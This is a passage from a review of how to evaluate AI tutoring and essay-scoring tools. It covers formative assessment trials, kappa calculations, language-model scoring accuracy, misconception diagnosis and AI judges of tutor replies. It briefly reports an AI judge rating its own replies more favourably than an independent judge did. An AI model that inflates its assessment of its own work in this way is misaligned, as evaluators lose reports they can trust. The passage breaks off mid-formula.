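An effect of 0.09 would put the average pupil in a programme school ahead of about 54 out of 100 pupils in the other schools. The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, just includes zero, so the trial doesn't firmly show that the programme worked. The interval also ends well below 0.4, which is strong evidence against an effect in the famous range for this programme in these schools.

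The trial's funder, the Education Endowment Foundation, described the result more favourably. Its *Embedding Formative Assessment* reports "two additional months' progress" and calls this good evidence that the programme is effective, but notes that there was no evidence of gains in English or mathematics specifically. A teacher reading about two months' progress would be unlikely to realise that the interval around the estimate includes zero.

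The trial might also understate what formative assessment can do. The comparison schools were free to use formative assessment in their own way, so the trial compared a training programme with ordinary practice, rather than formative assessment with none. When Anders and colleagues left out schools that had taken part in a similar programme, the effect rose to 0.11, with an interval just above zero. Participation was also uneven. Of the 70 programme schools, 58 were still involved at the end, and the programme's mentors rated only 14 as fully committed.

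Earlier, smaller studies had better results. The 2004 study by Wiliam, Black and colleagues found an average effect of 0.32 in classes whose teachers worked closely with researchers. The effect may have dropped from 0.32 to 0.09 because the early result was too optimistic, or because the ideas work less well when schools have to manage largely on their own. We can't tell which from the trial, because Anders and colleagues had no detailed measure of how teachers' practice changed. The Education Endowment Foundation's later *Embedding Formative Assessment – scale up evaluation* examined how the programme spread to more schools. It found that 56% of teachers noticed a change in their general practice, but it did not estimate the effect on attainment.

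### Objections to the theory

One problem with all these averages is that "formative assessment" can mean a monthly quiz, a class discussion or a checklist for one's own essay. Bennett argues that researchers can't sensibly summarise the effects of something so loosely defined, and that schools can't copy it because they don't know which features matter. Bennett wants specific programmes, each with an explanation of how it is supposed to work. Anders and colleagues reply that Embedding Formative Assessment is such a programme. That is only partly convincing, since the programme deliberately lets teachers choose their own techniques, and two teachers could follow it faithfully while using very different ones. Briggs and colleagues argue instead that researchers should include the different practices and find out which features go with larger effects.

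Bennett also doubts that general strategies can do much without knowledge of the subject. A teacher who wants to ask a good question about a story needs to know how students come to understand plot. Students might first grasp what a plot is, then identify parts such as the climax, and later see how events serve the author's purposes. Without a sequence like this in mind, the teacher won't know what to ask, how to interpret the answer or what to do next. Anders and colleagues take this argument seriously, but point out that a general approach allows a whole school to train together, and that some researchers think the existing evidence favours general strategies. The trial had no subject-specific version for comparison, so it can't show which approach works better.

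Black and Wiliam concede part of the point. They accept that a good explanation in mathematics differs from one in history, and that a rule for responding to students in one subject may be quite wrong in another. Evaluators can therefore take the question "Has the system found the real difficulty?" from the theory, but to answer it for a tutor that teaches fractions, for example, they need someone who knows how students go wrong with fractions.

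Black and Wiliam wrote about classrooms, where one teacher has perhaps thirty students, many of whom learn by overhearing an exchange or joining in. They complained that much of the research on feedback seemed to describe one teacher responding to one student's written work. A conversation with an AI tutor resembles the one-to-one situation they wanted to get away from. They also considered that situation far simpler than a classroom, because a teacher has to use one student's answer to get the others thinking, while a tutor has only one student to respond to. The theory's central idea, that the next step should depend on what the student has just shown, seems to apply to software too, but most of what it says about classmates doesn't, unless the tool involves them. An evaluator who looks only at the conversation could also miss the harm done if students who used to discuss their work with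 each other now take it to the tutor.

Black and Wiliam called their analysis "exploratory rather than definitive" and hoped it would guide further research. They concentrated on three of the five strategies and left a detailed treatment of peer- and self-assessment for elsewhere. This gap matters when judging AI tutors, because one of the main worries about them is that students will stop assessing their own work.

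### What an evaluator can take from this

The case for checking each link between a student's work and the student's learning doesn't depend on how large the average effect of formative assessment is. Even if that effect were zero, a misread essay would still be a poor basis for choosing what the student does next. Research also shows that these links do fail in practice. For example, feedback often lowers performance, and monitoring a class's progress in writing may not improve the writing.

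This research does not justify telling a school that an AI tutor will raise results by 0.4 standard deviations because it gives formative feedback. Even a forecast of 0.20 would be a guess, because that figure averages the effects of very different practices, nearly all of them carried out by teachers.

A bad forecast can ruin a trial as well as a purchase. Suppose researchers randomly assign individual students to use a tool or not, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. Approximately,

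students needed in each group = 16 / (effect size)²

Researchers who expect an effect of 0.4 will recruit 100 students for each group. If the true effect is 0.1, about what the English trial found, they need 1,600 per group. With only 100, they would miss the effect about nine times in ten and might well report that the tool doesn't work. Researchers who assign whole classes or schools generally need even more students, because students in the same school tend to get similar results.

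## Checking whether the system reads student work correctly

A trial with 1,600 students in each group is expensive, and there is little point in running one if the system misreads what students write. An evaluator can check this with a few hundred pieces of student work. The task is a sensible place to start, because a program can't read thinking that the task didn't prompt students to show.

### Does the task bring out the thinking?

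Suppose students taking a quiz have to choose the larger number, 0.45 or 0.2. Those who believe that a decimal with more digits is always larger will choose 0.45, and the program will correctly mark the answer right. They would get full marks on ten questions like this. If the choice were between 0.4 and 0.25 instead, they would choose 0.25. The program would read every answer correctly on both quizzes, but only the second would show the teacher the problem and give a reason to spend a lesson on decimals.

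An evaluator can look for this weakness without students. The evaluator lists the mistakes that matter for the next-step decision, then works through the task as a student who makes each mistake would. If any of these imagined students gets full marks, the task can't support the decision.

Billy's answer about the cereal box went wrong at a later point. It contained his thinking, but so briefly that the teacher needed to ask for more. Black and Wiliam borrow two terms from Davis for what the teacher might have been doing. In "evaluative listening" the teacher attends to whether an answer is correct, and in "interpretive listening" to what it reveals about how the student is thinking. Black and Wiliam also describe a teacher who asked a six-year-old drawing a daffodil what the flower was called. The child answered, "I think it's called Betty." This is wrong as an answer to a botany question,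 but it suggests that the child took "called" to mean a personal name. A program that compares her reply with "daffodil" would record that she can't name the flower, even though she may know what a daffodil is.

A correct answer can also fail to show what the student understands. In another of Black and Wiliam's examples, a student explains that one plant grew stronger than another because it had more light, but the teacher wanted an explanation of how light affects growth. A tutor can ask for that explanation, but a program that scores the answer only once needs a task that requests it from the start.

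Some researchers design tasks for this purpose. In *Automating Constructive Assessment with Large Language Models*, Takahashi, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2026) used short business cases with three errors built in. In one case, a company sorts its potential customers by the price range of its product, which describes the product, not the customers. Participants had to find each error and explain what was wrong with it, and an explanation earned no points if they had picked the wrong statement. The researchers also gave the 100 participants an ordinary reading test, to check that the cases measured more than reading comprehension. Under some conditions, ChatGPT's scores matched those of the human graders completely. The task design probably helped, because the grader knows in advance what each error is, which isn't true of an open-ended essay.

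### Quadratic weighted kappa

Once the task is sound, researchers usually compare the system's scores with human ones. The standard measure for essays is quadratic weighted kappa. It corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Each disagreement counts in proportion to the square of its size. On a three-point scale, a one-point difference counts ¼ and a two-point difference counts 1. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

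Suppose a teacher and a program both score 100 essays from 1 to 3:

| | Program: 1 | Program: 2 | Program: 3 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Teacher: 1** | 20 | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| **Teacher: 2** | 5 | 40 | 5 | 50 |
| **Teacher: 3** | 0 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| **Total** | 25 | 50 | 25 | 100 |

They disagree by one point on 20 essays and never by two, so the observed disagreement is 20 × ¼ = 5.

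For the chance figure, imagine that the program gave out the same number of 1s, 2s and 3s but at random. The expected number of essays in each cell is the row total times the column total, divided by 100. The cell for "teacher 1, program 3", for example, would hold 25 × 25 / 100 = 6.25 essays. Across the whole table, chance would produce 50 one-point differences and 12.5 two-point differences, so the expected disagreement is 50 × ¼ + 12.5 × 1 = 25. Therefore

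kappa = 1 − 5/25 = 0.80

The program also matched the teacher exactly on 80% of the essays, but it is a coincidence that this figure equals its kappa. A program that gave every essay a 2 would match the teacher on 50 essays and have a kappa of 0. A program that matched the teacher on 90 essays but confused 1s with 3s on the other ten would have a kappa of only 0.60.

The teacher and the program both gave 40 essays a score of 2. Suppose that 20 of these essays lack evidence, and the other 20 have plenty of evidence in no sensible order. The program gives all 40 writers the same comment: "Add evidence to support your claims." Kappa is still 0.80, because the formula doesn't include comments. But the comment gives 20 students the wrong next step. They will look for more evidence for essays that already have enough, which may make the essays more jumbled.

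We can measure this failure too. For categories that have no order, such as "needs evidence" and "needs organising", researchers often use the simpler Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The program recommends the right next step for half of these 40 essays, so observed agreement is 0.5. A program that always recommended evidence would also be right half the time by chance, so kappa for the next step is (0.5 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0. On the same batch of essays, the program has a kappa of 0.80 for its scores and 0 for its advice to the largest group of students.

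### How well language models score

The best recent comparison of essay scorers is *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026). Rangel and Davalos gave 22 language models the official rubric, but no scored essays to learn from, and asked them to score argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 10 on a scale from 1 to 6. Eighteen of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, so a school could run one without sending students' work to an outside company.

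| Scorer | Essays tested | Quadratic weighted kappa with human scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weakest open-weight model (gpt-oss-20b) | 1,000 | 0.268 |
| Median open-weight model | 1,000 | 0.481 |
| Best open-weight model (GLM-5.2) | 1,000 | 0.604 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50 | 0.734 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 50 | 0.748 |
| *Human raters with each other* | *Full dataset* | *0.745* |

Developers usually want a kappa of at least 0.70 before they use a program for real scoring. Only the two strongest Claude models reached it, while none of the open-weight models did. Those two agreed with the human raters about as well as human raters agree with one another. With only 50 essays, though, the 95% confidence interval for Claude Fable 5.1 runs from 0.59 to 0.85 and overlaps those of the best open-weight models on the same essays.

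A single kappa also doesn't show how a model's scores are wrong. All 18 open-weight models bunched their scores in the middle. Of the models' scores, 97% were 2s, 3s or 4s, compared with 85% of the human scores. When human raters gave an essay a 5 or 6, the median model gave the same score only 3% of the time. A teacher who relied on these scores to find students who need harder work or urgent help would miss most of them. The average error would not reveal the problem, because scoring weak essays too high and strong ones too low can cancel out. Kimi-K2.6, for example, had an average error of almost zero but bunched its scores like the rest.

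Rangel and Davalos built a scorer that used only an essay's word count. They used 100 human-scored essays to match lengths to scores, and on the remaining essays the scorer reached a kappa of 0.688, higher than any of the open-weight models. It scored so well because the human raters gave much higher scores to longer essays. Longer essays may well be better on average, but a student can't learn from a word count how to improve an essay, except by making it longer. A high kappa is therefore weak evidence that a program can identify what is good or bad in an essay, unless it is clearly higher than the kappa for length alone. Rangel and Davalos recommend that researchers report both.

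Combining essay length with the average score of the three best open-weight models worked well, reaching 0.758 with the same 100 essays for calibration. In one case, all three models had given a 610-word essay a 3. Accounting for its length raised the score to 4, closer to the human score of 5. A school that needs accurate scores could easily make this adjustment, but it adds nothing to the feedback the program can give the student about the essay.

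Results from one setting don't reliably carry over to another. According to Rangel and Davalos, the synthesis of 65 studies by Li, Chen and colleagues found kappas from 0.00 to 0.97. In their own data, the median open-weight model reached 0.58 on essays about car-free cities but 0.38 on essays about driverless cars. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) concludes that agreement is specific to the model, the prompt and the institution. A vendor's figure from another country's exam essays is a poor substitute for a test on a school's own assignments.

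Automated scoring has had more trouble with short answers than with essays. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) pooled 890 results from studies in which language models scored children's answers to the same ten questions. The best models that worked from instructions alone, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, did far worse than the specialised programs of 2012. Those models are now well out of date, and newer ones may do much better, but two other findings are still useful for planning an evaluation. The models agreed less with human raters on reading questions than on science questions, so an average over both can hide the weaker result. They also didn't reliably do best on the questions where human raters agreed most, so an evaluator can't assume that a question is safe to automate because teachers find it easy to mark.

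Hardy also notes that nearly every other published study of these ten questions left out either quadratic weighted kappa or some of the questions, and accuses researchers of hiding bad results. The omissions don't prove that, since researchers may have had other reasons for choosing a different measure. But if the missing results were worse, the published record looks better than it should.

Agreement with human graders is also different from consistency. A program could match human scores well on average and still give the same essay a 3 on Monday and a 5 on Tuesday. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) reports agreement and consistency separately for university exams, along with the accuracy of the feedback. The software can also change without the school's knowledge. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*,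 describes an earlier study in which the correlation between a model's scores and human scores fell between two dates, possibly because the developer had updated the model. A simple precaution is to rescore a fixed set of essays every month or so.

### What score agreement is good for

Score agreement is cheap to measure. Rangel and Davalos used a freely available collection of more than 17,000 essays with human scores. Running 1,000 of them through an open-weight model cost between $0.12 and $7.20. A developer can run this test on the day a new model comes out.

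It also catches gross errors. In the same study, the models' scores differed from the human score by two points or more on 5% to 18% of the essays. At least two-thirds of the models made an error this large on the same 36 essays. An evaluator could read those 36 in an afternoon and would learn more from them than from the overall kappa. The models had scored 24 of them too low, mostly long essays, and 12 too high, mostly short ones.

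Sometimes the score alone determines what happens to a student, as when a college uses an essay to place students in a writing course. A student who gets a 2 instead of a 4 may spend a term in the wrong class. The system's agreement with trained raters is close to what the college needs, though the college would still want to know whether those raters were mainly rewarding length.

The connection is looser for formative use because, as Wiliam notes, a next step can be clear when the student's exact level is not. Two teachers might disagree over whether an essay deserves a 3 or a 4, yet both see that the student never answers the opposing view and set the same exercise. Their disagreement would lower kappa without harming the student. An evaluator who rejects every feedback tool with a kappa below 0.70 could reject one that gives good advice. A very low kappa is still a reason for suspicion,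 because a program that can't tell a strong essay from a weak one has probably missed much of what makes them strong or weak.

### Testing the diagnosis

An evaluator has to test the system's diagnosis of a student's difficulty directly. Bennett's slips, misconceptions and gaps in knowledge are a good start, but Black and Wiliam also mention students who misunderstand the wording of a question and students who have the wrong idea of what good work looks like. For example, a student may think that a good autobiography gives the correct facts in order, with accurate punctuation, and so write a dull account with no feelings in it. A program that responds by correcting two commas has misdiagnosed the problem, and may well strengthen the student's belief that accurate punctuation is what makes an autobiography good.

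The most direct test is to give the system mistakes whose causes experts have already identified and see whether it identifies the same causes. In *MisconceptDialogue*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2026) gave five small open-weight models 220 examples of mistakes in mathematics and asked them to choose the underlying misconception from a list of 55. The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, chose correctly 54.5% of the time. That is far better than random guessing, which would be right less than 2% of the time, but a tutor that relied on this model would start from the wrong misconception in nearly half of these cases.

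The same study shows why spotting mistakes is the wrong test of a system. Mistral-7B was the best of the five models at judging whether students' answers were right or wrong in a realistic mixture of both, but the worst at naming the misconception, where it never scored above 25.5%.

The mix of right and wrong answers in the test also mattered. Two of the three collections of tutoring dialogues that Lee and colleagues used contained only wrong answers. On those, all five models seemed to improve when they could see the whole conversation instead of just the student's last answer. In the third collection, three-quarters of the answers were correct, and all five models got worse. The longer conversations had made them more likely to label any answer wrong, which raises scores when every answer in the test is wrong. An evaluator should therefore include plenty of correct work, because a tutor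 that finds mistakes in correct work will lead students to change answers that were already right.

Larger models might help, and so might training for the specific task. Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue*, trained one model to propose misconceptions and another to rank the most promising ones, and found that models trained this way can outperform larger commercial models. When Lee and colleagues tried the same general method with their small models, it raised Mistral-7B from 7.7% to 25.5% but made the strongest model slightly worse.

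**The limits of expert labels.** Experts don't always agree on a diagnosis either. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, by Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), two researchers independently classified what had gone wrong in 100 excerpts from online mathematics lessons with human tutors. They could decide that the student was unsure, had used numbers from another problem, had chosen the wrong operation, had a conceptual gap or had made a slip, or that the transcript didn't contain enough information to tell. They disagreed on 29 excerpts (Cohen's kappa was 0.588), then settled on a label for each through discussion.

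Cohn and colleagues compared these final labels with the diagnoses of three language models: GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models' kappas with the final labels were between 0.524 and 0.597, similar to the two researchers' initial agreement with each other. The models' kappas with one another were much higher, from 0.755 to 0.781, because they tended to make the same mistakes. In particular, they diagnosed conceptual gaps too often. The excerpts included only six slips, which the three models diagnosed correctly in four of 18 attempts and called conceptual gaps in 11.

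The models also tended to offer a diagnosis when they had too little information. The researchers decided that 21 of the excerpts didn't contain enough for a diagnosis, but each model flagged only 9 or 10 as insufficient. In one excerpt, the student stated two correct steps before the recording became too unclear to make out the final answer, yet all three models diagnosed a conceptual gap.

Taking a majority vote among the models didn't help (kappa 0.568), because a vote can only remove errors that the models don't share. Using a newer version of Gemini with far more time to reason didn't help either (0.594). This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to save money by having one language model check another's diagnoses, because agreement between them may only show that they have the same bias.

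The exact percentages shouldn't be taken as error rates for ordinary lessons, because Cohn and colleagues deliberately chose many excerpts that were hard to classify. The direction of the errors still matters, because a student who made a careless slip and gets a lesson on the concept loses time and may draw the wrong conclusion. One of the three experienced teachers and tutors Cohn and colleagues interviewed worried that such students would start to think "I'm bad at math".

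**Follow-up questions.** A tutor can test Bennett's "formative hypothesis" with another question, because a hypothesis makes predictions. Take the student who wrote 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, and consider what the same student would probably write next:

| Cause of the first mistake | 1/4 + 2/3 | 3/7 + 2/7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A slip | 11/12 | 5/7 |
| A belief that one adds the tops and adds the bottoms | 3/7 | 5/14 |
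| Never having met common denominators | 3/7, or no answer | 5/7 |

The first follow-up question separates the slip from the other two causes, but only the second separates the misconception from the gap in knowledge. A tutor that asks five more questions like the first gives the student practice but gets very little new information.

An evaluator can turn this into a test. After the tutor has made its diagnosis, the evaluator asks it to predict the student's answer to a new question, then lets the student answer. This is more demanding than asking for an explanation, because it is easy to invent a plausible explanation for a single mistake. There is also some reason to think the skill matters in teaching. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) cites research in science education by Chen and colleagues, who found that students learned more when their teachers could predict which wrong answers would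 be most popular. (Better teachers may simply be better at both.)

A correct diagnosis is useful only if the system acts on it. Lee and colleagues tested whether language-model tutors do this by giving them either the correct diagnosis of a student's misconception or a deliberately wrong one. The students were also simulated by language models. After tutoring, they solved a new problem 76.6% of the time when the tutor had the correct diagnosis and 80.8% of the time when it had the wrong one, a difference that could be due to chance. The tutors may not have used the diagnosis, or the simulated students may have been too easy to teach. Either way, an evaluator can't assume that a tutor with an accurate diagnosis will use it.

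Bennett's validity argument also requires agreement on next steps. For classroom teachers, Bennett thinks this agreement is easiest to check when two people teach a class together, since both know the students. Otherwise, teachers could video a lesson and note what they concluded and why, and experts could review the notes.

An evaluator could check an essay tool quite simply by having three teachers each read the same 100 drafts, without seeing the tool's comments or one another's. For each draft, the teachers write down what they would have the student do next and any other steps they would accept as reasonable. They can list several steps because a weak draft usually has more than one problem, and teachers can sensibly disagree about where to begin. The evaluator then counts how often the teachers accept the tool's suggestion and how often they accept one another's. If they accept each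 other's suggestions for 75 of the 100 drafts and the tool's for 70, the tool is doing nearly as well as a colleague would.

The tool also needs to score higher than a program that gives every draft the most common advice. If "add evidence" would be acceptable for 65 of the 100 drafts, that program would score 65, and the tool's 70 would be only five points better. The word counter was the same kind of baseline for essay scores.

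Tests like these take more work than calculating a kappa for scores. Before they labelled their 100 excerpts, Cohn and colleagues had two people label more than 500 examples over two weeks to make the definitions clear enough to use. A school can't do that for every product, but a developer can do it for a tutor that thousands of students use every day.

**Error rates for different students.** A system can be accurate on average and still misread one group of students. Suppose it diagnoses 90 out of 100 students correctly, and 80 of the 100 are fluent in English while 20 are still learning it. It could be right about 76 of the fluent students (95%) but only 14 of the learners (70%). Estimates from small groups are imprecise, however. With 14 correct out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 86%, so an evaluator should deliberately collect more work from the smaller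 groups.

Bennett points out that language learners sometimes make mistakes in mathematics because they misunderstand the words of the problem, and that a teacher who speaks only English may easily miss this. A language model that tends to attribute mistakes to conceptual gaps could miss it too, and teach fractions to a student who needed to know what "remainder" means.

Researchers can also change what they tell the system about a student while keeping the work the same. When Hardy gave ChatGPT the same third-grade story twice, it scored the story 1 out of 2 with the author described as White and 0 with the author described as Black. A single pair of scores isn't strong evidence, because ChatGPT may score the same story differently even when the prompt doesn't change. A proper test would use many pieces of work and score each version several times. Researchers would still need the comparison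 of error rates, because changing a label can't reveal whether a system misreads the way some students actually write.

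## Judging the feedback messages

A tutor that has correctly diagnosed a student's difficulty still has to write something that helps. Black and Wiliam call for feedback that "moves learners forward", and a verdict alone rarely does that. Suppose a student solves 3*x* + 5 = 20 by adding 5 to the right-hand side, gets *x* = 25/3, and receives the reply "Incorrect." A student who had merely slipped might then find the mistake, but one who believes this is how to remove the 5 won't know what to change. Hattie and Timperley (2007), in *The Power of Feedback*, conclude that telling students they are wrong is "of little use" without corrective information, because it doesn't show them how to respond next time.

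"The Power of Feedback" says that effective feedback answers three questions for the student: "Where am I going?", "How am I going?" and "Where to next?" These are close to the three processes in Black and Wiliam's grid. The message "Incorrect" answers only part of the second question.

### Four levels of feedback

Hattie and Timperley also sort feedback into four levels, according to what the message is about. For the essay arguing that the school day should start later, the levels might look like this:

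| Level | What the message is about | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Whether the work is correct or complete | "You haven't answered the objection that parents leave for work early." |
| Process | How to do this kind of work | "Before you plan your paragraphs, list the objections a parent might raise." |
| Self-regulation | How students check and direct their own work | "You know what a counterargument has to do. Does your third paragraph do it?" |
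| Self | The student as a person | "You're a talented writer!" |

Hattie and Timperley consider comments about the self the least effective, because they contain so little information about the work. In the meta-analyses they cite, the average effect of praise is only about 0.1 standard deviations. Comments on the task are the most common kind and can help a great deal, but the benefit often doesn't carry over to other tasks. In one study they describe, students improved only on the questions they had received feedback about. Hattie and Timperley think comments on process and self-regulation do more for deep understanding.

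Too much detail about the task can hinder learning. Hattie and Timperley describe a study of students who wrote commands to rotate a "turtle" on a computer screen. Students who got precise feedback after every attempt didn't learn to estimate the angle, while those who got less feedback used better strategies. An AI tutor that comments on every line of a student's working could cause the same problem.

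They add that feedback works best when a student has misinterpreted something. A student who lacks the necessary knowledge needs teaching first. A student who has never learned about common denominators, for instance, can't do much with the hint "look at the denominators again", however well the tutor words it.

Black and Wiliam give a good reason not to turn the four levels into a marking scheme, with two points for a comment on process and none for praise. They accept that the levels can classify "the surface features" of feedback, but they point out that a diagnosis has to come first and can't be restricted to one level. For example, the student who wrote a dull autobiography did so because only accurate facts and punctuation seemed to matter. "Say how you felt" is a comment on the task, and the student could follow it without learning why it improves the piece. This student also needs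 to understand what makes an autobiography good, so the best message combines two levels. A student who already understood that, but wrote a dull piece because time ran out, would need neither comment.

### One mistake and three replies

*Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (Al Hannan, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which a tutor tells a student that 1 is the smallest digit in 3,591 and asks for the next smallest. The student answers 9, and correctly explains that the 9 is in the tens place, the 5 in the hundreds and the 3 in the thousands. The student seems to think that "smallest digit" means the digit in the lowest place.

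Human raters judged three possible replies, paraphrased here, on four questions:

| Reply | Does it identify the mistake? | Does it locate the mistake? | Does it give guidance? | Is the next step clear? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Strong:** Compare the digits by their own value, not their place. As single numbers, which is smaller: 3, 5 or 9? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Middling:** We're looking at the value of single digits, not their place, so the next smallest is 3. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
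| **Weak:** You've misunderstood place value, because the 9 is actually in the hundreds place. | Yes | To some extent | To some extent | No |

The strong reply clears up the confusion and leaves the comparison to the student. The middling reply also clears it up, but then gives the answer, leaving the student nothing to do. The weak reply is false and contradicts something the student had right. The raters still decided that it identified the mistake and gave some guidance, because none of the four questions covers whether the reply is true.

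An evaluator should therefore check the facts first. In *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026) did this and counted any false reply as bad. Only about half of the replies from SocraticLM, a specialised tutoring model, passed the check.

Even after the strong reply, a student who answers 3 may only be following the instruction to treat the digits as single numbers. The tutor could check by asking for the smallest digit in 4,827. A student who has understood would answer 2, while one who still goes by place would answer 7.

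### How people rate the replies

The four questions come from *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2024), which proposed eight dimensions for rating a tutor's reply to a mistake in mathematics. The other four dimensions are whether the reply gives away the answer, makes sense in the conversation, has an encouraging tone and sounds human. The four raters had computer science degrees and weren't required to have teaching experience.

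*Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on four of the dimensions. More than 50 teams built programs to predict how people would rate replies from seven language models and from human tutors. Human raters judged that, of the 1,547 replies in the test set, 74% clearly identified the student's mistake, 58% clearly located it, 53% gave good guidance and only 49% made the next step clear. An evaluator who checked only whether the tutors noticed mistakes would have missed how often they failed to give good guidance or make the next step clear. The language models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

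Some replies are hard to rate because the rating depends on what the student misunderstood. In the dialogue that gave the teams the most trouble, seven people share 42 cookies, 63 pieces of candy and 21 brownies, and each gets "the same number of each dessert". The student correctly works out 6 cookies, 9 pieces of candy and 3 brownies per person, then rejects this because 6, 9 and 3 are different numbers. GPT-4 replied that the calculation was correct and explained what the question meant. The raters gave this reply "no" on all four dimensions. The reply did leave the student with nothing to do, and it called a student who had just rejected the right answer "correct". But the student had misunderstood the wording of the question, and GPT-4 explained it, so an experienced teacher might have rated the reply more generously.

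In *MathTutorBench*, Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025) took a different approach. They trained a model to distinguish expert teachers' replies from novices' replies, which it does with high accuracy, and used it to score AI tutors. They found that skill at solving problems "does not immediately translate to good teaching", and that the two seem to trade off against each other. This is a good reason not to choose a tutor by its mathematics results. However, their method rewards replies that resemble an expert's, and an expert-sounding reply to the wrong difficulty won't help the student. (Another benchmark, TutorBench, goes beyond text, but according to Al Hannan and colleagues it takes substantial computing power to run.)

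Rating more dimensions doesn't necessarily provide more information. In *Psychometric Analysis of MRBench V2*, Sharma (2026) analysed ratings of 200 tutoring dialogues on all eight dimensions. Six of the eight formed a single scale, so replies rated highly on one tended to be rated highly on the others. The remaining two didn't behave as intended. Sharma also found that the ratings weren't equivalent for language models of different sizes, so the same score may not mean quite the same thing for a small model as for a large one. It is still unknown whether the ratings predict anything about learning.

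### How far to trust the raters

Human raters agree with one another fairly well. Kochmar and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, of 0.65 for Maurya's four raters. The six organisers of the competition reached 0.64 on 83 replies, then discussed their disagreements before rating the rest.

This shows that people with similar backgrounds can apply the same definitions consistently, but not that teachers would agree with their ratings. Al Hannan and colleagues call the ratings "expert pedagogical judgments", which is generous, since the raters were computer science graduates and the researchers who ran the competition.

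Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers often use an AI judge, a language model that rates the replies of other systems. One popular choice is Prometheus 2, an open-weight model built for this purpose. When Maurya and colleagues compared AI judges' ratings with human ones, most of the correlations were negative, meaning the judges tended to prefer the replies that people thought were worse.

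In *AITutor-EvalKit*, Naeem, Maurya and colleagues (2025) tested Prometheus 2, GPT-5 and LoMTL, a small model they had trained on human ratings. They used the competition's test set, so their results are comparable with those of the competing teams. The table shows the percentage of replies that each judge rated the same as people did, choosing from "yes", "to some extent" and "no". The top row shows an imaginary judge that always answers "yes".

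| Judge | Identifies the mistake | Locates the mistake | Gives guidance | Next step is clear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always "yes" | 74% | 58% | 53% | 49% |
| Prometheus 2 | 58% | 53% | 31% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 68% | 70% | 58% |
| LoMTL | 86% | 67% | 63% | 70% |
| Best team on each dimension | 88% | 77% | 71% | 76% |

Prometheus 2 did worse than the imaginary judge on every dimension, and GPT-5 did worse on identifying mistakes. This comparison is somewhat unfair to them, because a judge that always says "yes" can never find a bad reply. The competition therefore ranked teams by macro F1, which averages how well a judge handles each of the three ratings, so that a rare rating counts as much as a common one. On identifying mistakes, always saying "yes" has a macro F1 of 0.28, GPT-5 reached 0.53 and the best team reached 0.72. The best scores were lower for locating mistakes (0.60)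 and giving guidance (0.58). GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and newer judges may be more accurate, but an evaluator would have to test them to know.

AI judges can also favour their own work. Petukhova and colleagues had GPT-5 and LoMTL rate the same factually correct replies, all written by GPT-5. GPT-5 rated 76% of them as making the next step clear, compared with 20% for LoMTL. When the researchers read the replies, they found that many contained the full solution and left the student little to do, so GPT-5 may have rated replies as helpful because they were complete.

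SocraticLM had the opposite weakness. LoMTL rated 92% of its replies as making the next step clear, but only 5% as clearly identifying the student's mistake. SocraticLM often asked general questions about the problem, which gave students something to do but had little connection to their mistakes. An evaluator who looked only at whether the next step was clear would rank this tutor near the top.

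Petukhova and colleagues also asked ten people to compare pairs of replies. GPT-5 agreed less with the people's choices (Cohen's kappa 0.44) than LoMTL did (0.52). But the people's agreement with one another was only 0.55, so much of the disagreement may come from how hard the task is.

Style may also affect a judge's ratings. In another part of the competition, teams had to identify which of nine tutors wrote each reply, and the best program was right 97% of the time. Programs are much better at recognising who wrote a reply than at telling whether it is good. A judge that has learned to favour one tutor's phrasing could rate that tutor highly regardless of how well it teaches.

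### A comparison of commercial tutors

In July 2026, Al Hannan and colleagues used a small judge called FATE to compare four commercial chatbots. They gave each chatbot dialogues from the competition and had FATE rate the replies:

| Chatbot | Identifies the mistake | Locates the mistake | Gives guidance | Next step is clear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 78% | 90% | 63.5% |
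| ChatGPT 5.5 Instant | 98% | 75.5% | 90% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.5% | 77.5% | 90.5% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.5% | 72.5% | 85.5% | 46.5% |

All four did worst at making the next step clear, the dimension closest to Black and Wiliam's definition of formative assessment. This finding would be important if FATE were reliable, but there are reasons to doubt that it is.

FATE learned from about 2,500 replies that people had rated and over 12,000 that Claude Opus 4.7 had written when asked for good, average or poor ones. Most of its training therefore depends on how Claude distinguishes good replies from poor ones. In 70% of cases, FATE correctly rated whether the next step was clear, with a macro F1 of 0.55, slightly lower than before the researchers added Claude's examples. Its accuracy rises to 84% if "to some extent" counts as "yes". Al Hannan and colleagues don't describe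 the replies they used for this test or report that anyone checked FATE's ratings of the four chatbots.

Errors on this scale can distort a comparison badly. Suppose, for simplicity, that FATE only has to decide whether the next step is clear or unclear, and that it is right 70% of the time in both cases. Then

reported share = 0.7 × true share + 0.3 × (1 − true share)

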